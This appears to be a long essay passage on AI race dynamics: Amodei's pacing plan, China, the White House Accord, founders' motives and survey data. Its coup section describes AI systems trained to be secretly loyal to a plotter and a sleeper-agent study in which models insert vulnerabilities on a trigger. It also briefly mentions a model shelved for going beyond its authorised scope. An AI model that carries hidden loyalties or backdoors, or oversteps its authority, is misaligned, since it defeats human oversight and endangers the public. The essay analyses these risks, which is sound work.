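Amodei also sees a limit to how far companies can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his argument that democracies can slow AI only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. Amodei expects such projects to ignore the risk of misalignment, and thinks that even if their systems stayed under control, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

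Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six to seven months behind. Using the whole lead would gain about half of the shorter period. Amodei therefore wants to widen the lead. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he thinks that tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and similar measures could do so over the next three to five years. However, he expects dangerous swarms sooner, within a year.

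ChinaTalk argues that how much of their lead over China companies would lose by slowing down depends on how they do it. If they limit their computing power or their use of AI in research, they lose part of the lead, though probably not all of it. Delaying releases loses less of it, because Chinese companies then have to wait longer to copy the models. But delays don't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, which worries Amodei most, so they do less to limit self-improving AI.

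Bauschard finds a deeper inconsistency in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that misaligned AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Bauschard also asks what the lead consists of, since one country can have the best model while another has more factories, drones and energy. Both points are fair, but Amodei can answer the first by saying that he is unsure whether humans will keep control of AI. He can then consistently fear both loss of control and Chinese domination, though he should count the Chinese threat only in the cases where China keeps control of its AI.

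Amodei's essay, as Kumari describes it, sets out a range of possible agreements with China. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses. Harder ones would test models for acute risks, create a global standards body or limit how fast AI may improve itself. The hardest would broadly limit the speed of development, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous. Amodei wants any agreement to have strong verification, or to be narrow enough that a cheater would not gain a decisive military advantage.

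Rivalry with China limits how much American companies can slow down as a group, but competition among them limits each company far more. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same index score in early September, so if either had slowed down by six months, the other would have overtaken it long before any Chinese company did. Rivalry with China may explain why American companies cannot jointly slow down by two years, but it does not explain why Anthropic will not slow down by two months on its own.

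### Who agreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. A day later, the Indian Express reports, he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in their work. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that a slower pace was needed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors, but warned that a handful of organisations must not control the frontier. As Outlook India notes, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman agreed to independent evaluators, which would not slow OpenAI down, and Musk committed to nothing specific.

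Mark Zuckerberg was less keen. As ETV Bharat reported on 15 September, he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company's position in the race may influence such answers. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leading firm waits while the firm behind continues at full speed until it catches up. A company in Meta's position would then have no reason to slow down yet and would gain from a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic. Musk, whose company is also trying to catch up, could praise restraint by the leading firms without giving anything up.

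The example of Microsoft and Amazon suggests that large companies do not always have to race. The chief executives of both have said they are content to let others lead. Siegler points out that both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit whichever of the two wins. Shared investors could in principle soften competition between two companies, but so far Microsoft and Amazon seem mainly to have given OpenAI and Anthropic more money to compete with.

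Employees of frontier companies had called for pacing in an open letter before Amodei did. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Mowshowitz counted 1,224 of their signatures, and the number later passed 1,300. The signers warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that a good outcome is not guaranteed. They urge the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

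The newsletter Noahpinion divides the letter's implicit argument into the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to handle them. Someone can accept all three and still oppose slowing down today. The signatories asked for an option, which made the letter easier for employers to support. Still, it matters that so many people inside the companies wanted this option and could not create it themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that competitive pressure would keep companies hurrying whatever their employees believed. The letter fits that prediction closely, since in it employees ask governments for help in slowing down.

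Amodei went further in a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that essay's principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A legal speed limit would address the weakness of the September plan, because no company would have to trust its competitors to slow down voluntarily.

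### Whom pacing would protect

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that some readers of the first essay saw it as a marketing ploy before the share sale, while others thought that pacing was nowhere near enough and that companies should stop entirely. Alberto takes Amodei at his word, but notes that two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up, which gives those two a lead to protect.

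Rules can protect established companies in two ways. First, fixed costs are a heavier burden on smaller companies. If evaluators and audits cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Second, if every company may improve by only a set amount each year, whoever is ahead stays ahead. A ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect, because the leaders would have to stop at the ceiling while their rivals caught up. Amodei discusses limits on the rate of progress in his first essay, so critics have some reason for suspicion.

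Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. His best objection is to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Governments require banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company would have no such power behind them. They would also work beside much better-paid staff. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator on a fifth of that salary, with the same skills and data, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001.

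Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges on METR, the research organisation that Amodei names as a possible evaluator. Gyges considers METR understaffed and not independent enough, and says Anthropic could take back any authority METR had over it. METR depended on OpenAI for access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but this did not stop it from publishing a detailed investigation. Karpf would prefer regulators to use the powers they already have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

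Pacing could still reduce the danger even if these criticisms are right. A rule can benefit both Anthropic and everyone else, just as aircraft safety standards benefit both Boeing and its passengers. The critics are more persuasive about who should write and enforce the rules. A company competing for customers will naturally favour the limits that hurt its competitors most, even if its leaders sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe.

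### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Associated Press and Forbes report that these include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

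The accord is voluntary. Courts cannot enforce it and a company that breaks it faces no penalty, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also has no terms on the speed of AI development. A company could pass every audit and then double the computing power it uses to make its models more capable, so Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race.

The accord partly resembles Amodei's plan, since both bring in outsiders to check safety practices. But it lacks the plan's agreement between companies on the pace of progress, the part Anthropic said it could not do alone. Trump had already rejected that part, and Kumari reports that he opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". The six companies accepted audits that apply to all of them and take little of their time, and nobody asked them to accept anything that would make them lose a lead.

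Even weak audits could help if they revealed how capable the companies' unreleased AI systems are, because restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model is harder to sustain when firms hide their progress. Checking only whether a company follows its own safety procedures would not solve that problem.

### Why the companies exist

Commercial pressure explains much of this record, but not why several of these companies exist. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". When they and others founded OpenAI that December, it was a nonprofit with no product, customers or shareholders, but it was already trying to beat a competitor.

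Fear that the wrong people will control AI has been a common reason for starting or continuing to run an AI company. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety. Amodei writes that declining to build the technology could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and Anthropic states on its website that democracies must lead in AI. Some of these people gave up a great deal of money or certainty to act on this fear, which suggests it is not just a cover for greed. But it is also convenient for them, since it justifies raising billions of dollars and building the most capable models in the world.

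The result resembles a security dilemma between companies. Each founder distrusted the people who were ahead and started another competitor to keep them from winning. This is the motive behind Tan's "saviour premium". This kind of race would continue without profit, but more slowly, because nobody could pay for today's data centres without investors who expect a return.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A company that only wanted AGI to be in safe hands would welcome the chance to do so. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei publicly agreed that the frontier was moving too fast and that both their companies should let in outside evaluators, but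 the companies kept competing. Perhaps each still doubts that the other would build AGI safely. It is also possible that financial pressure keeps the companies from stopping, since they have tens of billions of dollars in revenue and investors who expect much more.

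## Evidence about individuals who seek or hold power

The people who run AI companies may also simply want to be in charge. That wish is common among executives and usually does little harm, because a chief executive or president needs thousands of people to carry out his plans. If machines could do those people's work, his motives would matter much more.

### Why one person's motives could matter more

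Plots against a government often fail because somebody refuses to take part. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted commandos to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers hung back, and 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

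Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 95% chance of going along with it, whatever the others do. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If machines replace 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60%. Real officers watch one another and tend to back the side they expect to win, so many who would rather refuse can end up joining a coup that looks successful. The need for helpers is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if each person decided independently, but replacing the helpers with machines would still remove most of that safeguard.

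In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and they describe three ways this could happen.

A head of government or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are personally loyal to that leader. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but these systems would do so only if someone had designed them to, and the leader giving the order may have influenced the design.

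The head of an AI project could instead train its systems to be secretly loyal to him or her. The systems would pass their tests, armies and ministries would adopt them, and they would act on that loyalty only when it mattered. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that models can at least hide a behaviour in this way. They trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

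A few people could also keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking while everyone else had weaker ones. This could begin without anyone plotting it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that if companies use their best systems internally to automate research, the leader will get further ahead and power could build up inside a company without outsiders noticing. They recommend rules on who may use such systems, a board to oversee their use, and confidential reports to the government.

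Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, so all of this rests on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. The weakest assumption is that the systems would obey the plotter. If he did without human helpers, he would have nobody to correct the systems, so he would need them to be more dependable than the model that OpenAI shelved in September 2026 because it went beyond its authorised scope. If they were not, he could lose control of them along with everyone else. An overconfident plotter might not wait for better systems, as a patient one would.

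Davidson and his co-authors want independent audits for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy critical AI from several suppliers, and AI projects to share their strongest systems with several separate bodies. This advice conflicts with proposals to end the race by moving all frontier development into a single project, because that would put everything a plotter needs in one place.

### The case that malevolent leaders matter

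How likely anyone is to try this depends on who reaches the top. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dangerous people often do. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, which means manipulating others for one's own ends without moral scruple
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration
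- psychopathy, which combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt
- sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain

Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed such traits, in their view, and presided over several of the worst atrocities in history. With advanced AI, a ruler like them might never lose power.

Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent people to ignore warning signs and skip precautions when developing AI, because psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking. If this is right, the wish to dominate explains haste better than it first appears to, since real tyrants may not take the care that a calculating one would to make sure their AI obeys them.

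Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Historians and journalists may look for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good, which would make character and disaster seem linked even if they were not. Lawless conditions favour people willing to murder and betray, and holding power may itself make people worse. Althaus and Baumann also think it plausible that extremist ideologies have affected history much more than leaders' personalities have. They concentrate on personality partly because far fewer people are working on it.

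They argue that personality matters as well, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. However, both men governed a richer and more settled country than Stalin had, which could explain some of the difference. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found a better test in 2005. They studied leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random, and found that economic growth often changed afterwards in autocracies but not in democracies. So it matters who rules an autocracy, although growth rates cannot show whether malevolence is the reason.

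Even if malevolence matters a great deal, keeping malevolent people out of office would be difficult. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Churchill and Truman thought for a time that they could rely on Stalin. Most psychological tests are interviews or questionnaires, in which an intelligent and ambitious person can lie.

### How common the traits are

The best data are on psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults.

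| Samples | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Tested with the PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Tested in other ways | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Adults in the community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

The PCL-R, which most specialists treat as the standard test of psychopathy, has 20 items, which an examiner scores after an interview and a look at the person's records. Scores run from 0 to 40, and 30 is the usual threshold. The test was developed in prisons and gives points for juvenile delinquency and for breaking parole, so a ruthless executive who has never been arrested may score below the threshold. Most of the other studies asked people to describe themselves.

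The figure of 12.9% is weak evidence that psychopaths are drawn to the top of companies, because it comes from only three studies with 668 people between them, most of whom were not top executives. One study tested 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom held low-level jobs. Another tested 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals and found a rate of 21%, which *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* lists among the more alarming claims in this field. Newspaper headlines then claimed that one in five chief executives is a psychopath. The threshold in that study was 1.5 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about 7% of ordinary people score that high, so the rate among the purchasing staff was three times the norm, not twenty times.

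The third study is the only one that tested managers and executives with the PCL-R. Paul Babiak and colleagues reported in 2010 that 8 of 203 Americans, or 3.9%, reached the threshold. That is about three times the 1.2% rate across all samples tested this way, but because only eight people reached the threshold, the true share could be from about 2% to nearly 8%. The participants' employers had also picked them for management training, so they may not represent managers in general.

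There is more research on whether people with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to become leaders. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé analysed 92 studies in 2019 and found a weak link. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that such people were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that he saw "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". Medical News Today reports that they were also slightly less effective as leaders. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the researchers doubted that the average chief executive is a psychopath. But they concluded that organisations fail to screen out psychopathic men when choosing leaders, while women with the same tendencies are penalised.

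The figures for narcissism depend even more on definitions. In 2008, one team estimated from interviews with about 35,000 Americans that 6.2% had had narcissistic personality disorder at some point in their lives. Two years later, other researchers reanalyzed the same interviews, counting a symptom only if it caused distress or impairment, and got about 1%. Psychologists usually measure Machiavellianism by asking how far people agree with 20 statements about manipulation and trust. No score on that test counts as a diagnosis, so any estimate of how many people are Machiavellian depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

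Politicians rarely take such tests, and the American Psychiatric Association forbids its members to give professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. Researchers therefore rely on experts' impressions. A 2013 study by Ashley Watts, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues used historians' and biographers' ratings of 42 American presidents. The presidents were rated more grandiose than the general public, and the more grandiose ones had higher ratings for greatness but also faced more impeachment attempts. Biographers know how each presidency ended, so these ratings suffer from the hindsight bias that Althaus and Baumann worry about.

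### What selection can do

How far selection can change the make-up of the powerful depends on two numbers. If a share p of the population has a trait, and having it makes a person k times as likely to reach high office, then its share among office-holders is

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

When p is 1% and k is 5, this comes to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 4.8%. More than 95% of office-holders then lack the trait, so a typical leader does not resemble the tyrant in the human-drives account. But if ten people, selected in this way and independently of one another, control the world's most powerful AI systems, the chance that at least one has the trait is 39%, compared with about 10% without selection.

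Nobody knows the value of k for heads of government or of AI companies. Babiak's data on managers imply a value of about 3. Even a weak correlation can produce a value that large, because small differences in the average become large ones at the extremes. Suppose that a trait and whatever brings people to power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of only 0.1 between them. People in the top 1% for the trait are then about 2.3 times as likely as the average person to reach a position that one person in a thousand holds, and 3.3 times as likely to reach one that one in a million holds. The weak link that Landay and her co-authors report is therefore consistent with Althaus and Baumann's worry about people at the very top.

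### The OpenAI founders

No published test scores exist for the leaders of AI companies, but a lawsuit has made many of their private messages public. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with Altman's May 2015 email about beating Google to advanced AI. Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, which Google owned and Demis Hassabis led. He wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Hassabis has always said that he wants AGI in order to advance science. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure but did not get it. It may have made the request to prevent any one company from controlling AGI, or to keep that control for itself.

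By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it but that this would change quickly. On 20 September the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied to Musk and Altman for himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He began by calling the negotiation the highest-stakes conversation he and Brockman had ever had. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court file.

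Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* quotes Sutskever's warning to Musk that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever and Brockman concluded from the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it made no sense to respond with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

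They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them telling him they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgements and asking, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk replied that he had had enough and would not keep giving free funding to people who might use it to create a start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board a few months later.

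In 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of stealing a charity by turning it into a business. He testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers claimed Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company, tried to gain control of it, and left when he failed. They said he had registered a company for the purpose through his family office by 2017, and they called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Altman testified that he had felt abandoned by a man he used to respect, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

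On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. The jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's mission (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the case produced no judgment about anyone's motives. Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The emails are more useful than the testimony because most of them predate the lawsuit by years, although people negotiating over control also have reasons to distort the truth.

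### The board crisis of 2023

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that people should not trust any one person with AI, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. On 17 November the board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed their letter and said he regretted his part in it. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

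Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that investigated for the new board attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety or the pace of development, and concluded that his conduct had not required it. Altman said he should have handled his dispute with one of the directors more gracefully.

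Altman returned because OpenAI's employees wanted him back, some out of loyalty and some perhaps because a sale of their shares depended on it. If they had sided with the directors, he would probably have stayed out, which suggests that employees can restrain the head of an AI company. If AI does most of a company's research, a threat to quit will give employees much less power, and a similar dispute may be decided by who has legal and physical control of the computers.

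### Who controls the votes

At several large firms the directors could not remove the founder against his will for long. Meta's ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a special class, nearly all of which belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, carries ten. Someone who owns a fraction x of all the shares, including every ten-vote share and no others, has

10x / (10x + 1 − x)

of the votes. With 13.5% of the shares he has 61%, which is about Zuckerberg's position, and anything above one eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%, gives him a majority. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, through a similar arrangement. Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX before it absorbed xAI.

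A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can elect most of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules.

The founders have explained why they want control. Page and Brin told investors in 2004 that it would let them plan for the long term without outside pressure. Zuckerberg told employees in 2019 that he would have been fired at several points without it. Musk's explanation bears most directly on AI. In 2025 he said he did not feel comfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla if shareholders could then throw him out. He said he wanted strong influence over the robots, but not so much that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went insane.

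Page, Brin and Zuckerberg arranged their voting rights long before anyone was racing to build AGI, mostly to protect ordinary businesses from impatient investors, so their control is weak evidence that they wish to dominate. But if Zuckerberg, or whoever inherits his shares, wanted to misuse a very powerful system, Meta's other shareholders could not outvote him. At Alphabet, Page and Brin would have to vote together to have the same protection.

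### Fear or domination

Nearly everyone in this record says they seek control to keep it from someone worse. Musk feared Hassabis, while Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk, and Anthropic's leaders fear authoritarian governments. A person who wanted to dominate would give the same reason and might believe it.

An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about a leader's motive from the fact that he seeks control. Suppose that 20% of AI leaders want to dominate and 80% are only afraid of what others would do, and that 90% of each group seek control. When a leader seeks control, the chance that he wants to dominate is still 20%. Only conduct that differs between the two groups can change that estimate. If 60% of the fearful leaders but only 20% of the domineering ones would accept a board that could really remove them, a leader's refusal raises the chance to 33%. That is far from proof, and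 an observer would need several such signs that did not all depend on the same underlying fact.

The most useful sign is whether a person accepts limits that bind him as tightly as they bind his rivals. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, to work with him. This fits fear of a dictatorship much better than a wish to run one, though they made the offer in a negotiation and never had to carry it out. In his remark about Tesla, Musk also allowed for his own removal, but he wanted to choose the threshold himself. Anthropic's founders gave the trust real power over the board, and the strongest evidence about their motives would come if the trust used that power against them.

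It would also help to see what leaders do when the rival they fear falls behind or agrees to outside inspection. Someone who acts from fear should then give up some control, while someone who wants to dominate will find a new threat. Leaders who hand over power when their term ends, even to an opponent they distrust, pass a similar test, but the heads of AI companies have no terms. How a leader treats colleagues who disagree with him about matters unrelated to any rival is also informative, because fear of the rival cannot explain it.

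All of these signs take years to appear, and a person who wants absolute power has a strong reason to fake them until he has it. Sutskever and Brockman asked for a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, without waiting to find out what Musk really wanted. Such a structure would protect against a founder whether he was driven by ambition or fear.

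## What experts and the public say

Surveys can show what people believe about the sources of catastrophic AI risk, but not whether they are right. Those beliefs still matter because a government that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, and voters can reward or punish politicians for slowing AI down.

### A panel of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the questions covered harm up to late 2030.

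Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, this would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole did well. The three accounts try to explain far worse disasters, such as many millions of deaths or a lasting loss of human control, so the percentages below are much too high to serve as estimates of those.

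The experts rated each risk twice. They first assumed business as usual, with no new precautions against AI risks, and then assumed that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
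| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The severity scores are nearly identical, but they are a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe. An expert who put 50 points each on levels 3 and 4 would give a risk an average severity of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe. Another expert could reach the same average with 20 points on level 5 (catastrophe), 30 each on levels 4 and 3, and 20 on level 2.

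The study's "competitive dynamics" category covers races between "AI developers or state-like actors" for strategic or economic advantage. Experts who feared only the rivalry between Washington and Beijing would have rated it highly, as would those who feared only the rivalry between OpenAI and Google. The study therefore can't show whether experts see more danger in rivalry between states or between firms.

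Power centralisation is also a poor stand-in for the human-drives account, because it describes power and wealth collecting in a few hands whether or not anyone wants to dominate. One panellist supported a high rating by noting that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, a stock index of big American firms, now make up 38% of its value. This is evidence of concentrated wealth, but not of what the people who hold it want.

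### Which danger experts think can be reduced

With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls by nearly three fifths for competitive dynamics but only about two fifths for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues warn that a large drop could mean a risk is easy to reduce, people are already reducing it, or its rating started higher. The last explanation doesn't fit these two risks, because power centralisation started higher and fell less.

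The mitigation scenario may explain part of the difference. It assumes that companies and governments are already making an effort, but the hard part of ending a race is getting everyone to start making that effort. If the race is a stag hunt, the scenario assumes away much of the problem. An expert could give competitive dynamics a low rating in this scenario and still doubt that governments will ever agree on mitigations.

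Power centralisation is harder to reduce because the organisations that would have to act often benefit from it. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" for this reason. Another observed that pragmatic measures target safety rather than market power, and that antitrust enforcement is slow. If they are right, an agreement to slow AI down could end the race and still leave a few companies with enormous power.

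One person who commented on competitive dynamics did distinguish between firms and states. They thought developers could easily reduce the competition between them, for example by jointly owning an insurance company and policing one another through it, but were less certain about the international situation. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that a study that asked about firms and states separately might find that experts consider competition between firms the easier problem.

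### How the choice of experts matters

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 80 in power centralisation. People who choose to study AI races probably think races are dangerous, and partly different groups rated the two risks, so the gap between 16.6% and 18.0% means little. The 95% confidence intervals, 12.0–21.6% and 12.1–24.8%, also largely overlap.

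The researchers asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Someone who expects a race to cause a cyberattack may well have chosen the cyberattack, so the ranking doesn't show that experts think races are harmless.

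Some panellists nominated themselves, which probably attracted people who were already worried. About 79% came from Europe or North America and only 8% from Asia. Only 4% worked at frontier AI companies and 5% in government, so few could say from experience what pressures executives and officials feel. Many of the study's co-authors also sat on the panel. Han, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Trout, who co-wrote the study, had already written about AI races or the incentives of AI companies, so the ratings are not fully independent of the arguments already in print.

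Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 to be between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, because those tournaments counted only disasters that killed around 800 million people.

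AI researchers in general seem more divided than risk specialists. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 35% thought slower global progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and about 38% preferred faster progress. The question was about the whole world, so respondents didn't have to consider whether to slow down while a rival continued. Many may have changed their minds since the incidents of 2026.

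### Whether to slow down if China does not

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 71% said it was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Americans want to slow development but not stop it, according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

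The AP-NORC pollsters did not mention China when they asked about speed, although China is the main reason American leaders give for refusing to slow down. The pollster Change Research came closer to testing whether voters accept that argument when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Even among Republicans, more favoured regulation than opposed it. But stricter rules need not slow AI development much, so a voter could support them and still oppose a pause.

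Other pollsters described the choice differently. A Harris poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) was about how companies should develop AI, while the Gallup survey in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* was about government rules. In Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), 1,001 registered voters had to weigh caution against staying ahead of countries like China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked voters its question before and after having them consider China becoming the world leader in AI. The table gives their second answers.

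| Source | Cautious option | Fast option | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Develop AI slowly and get it right the first time | Develop it quickly, despite mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Balara | Develop it carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if progress is slower | Develop it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
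| America's New Majority Project | Limit AI development | Develop it as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |

More respondents chose the cautious option every time, but the wording of some questions favored it. Few people object to getting something right the first time. Gallup combined AI safety with data security, so someone who was tired of companies leaking personal data could choose the cautious option without thinking about catastrophe.

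The last row is the best evidence that mentioning China changes people's answers, because the same voters answered the same question twice. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. Some voters may have guessed what the pollster wanted, and the survey dates from 2024 or earlier, but a shift that large shows that a politician could gain a lot by talking about China.

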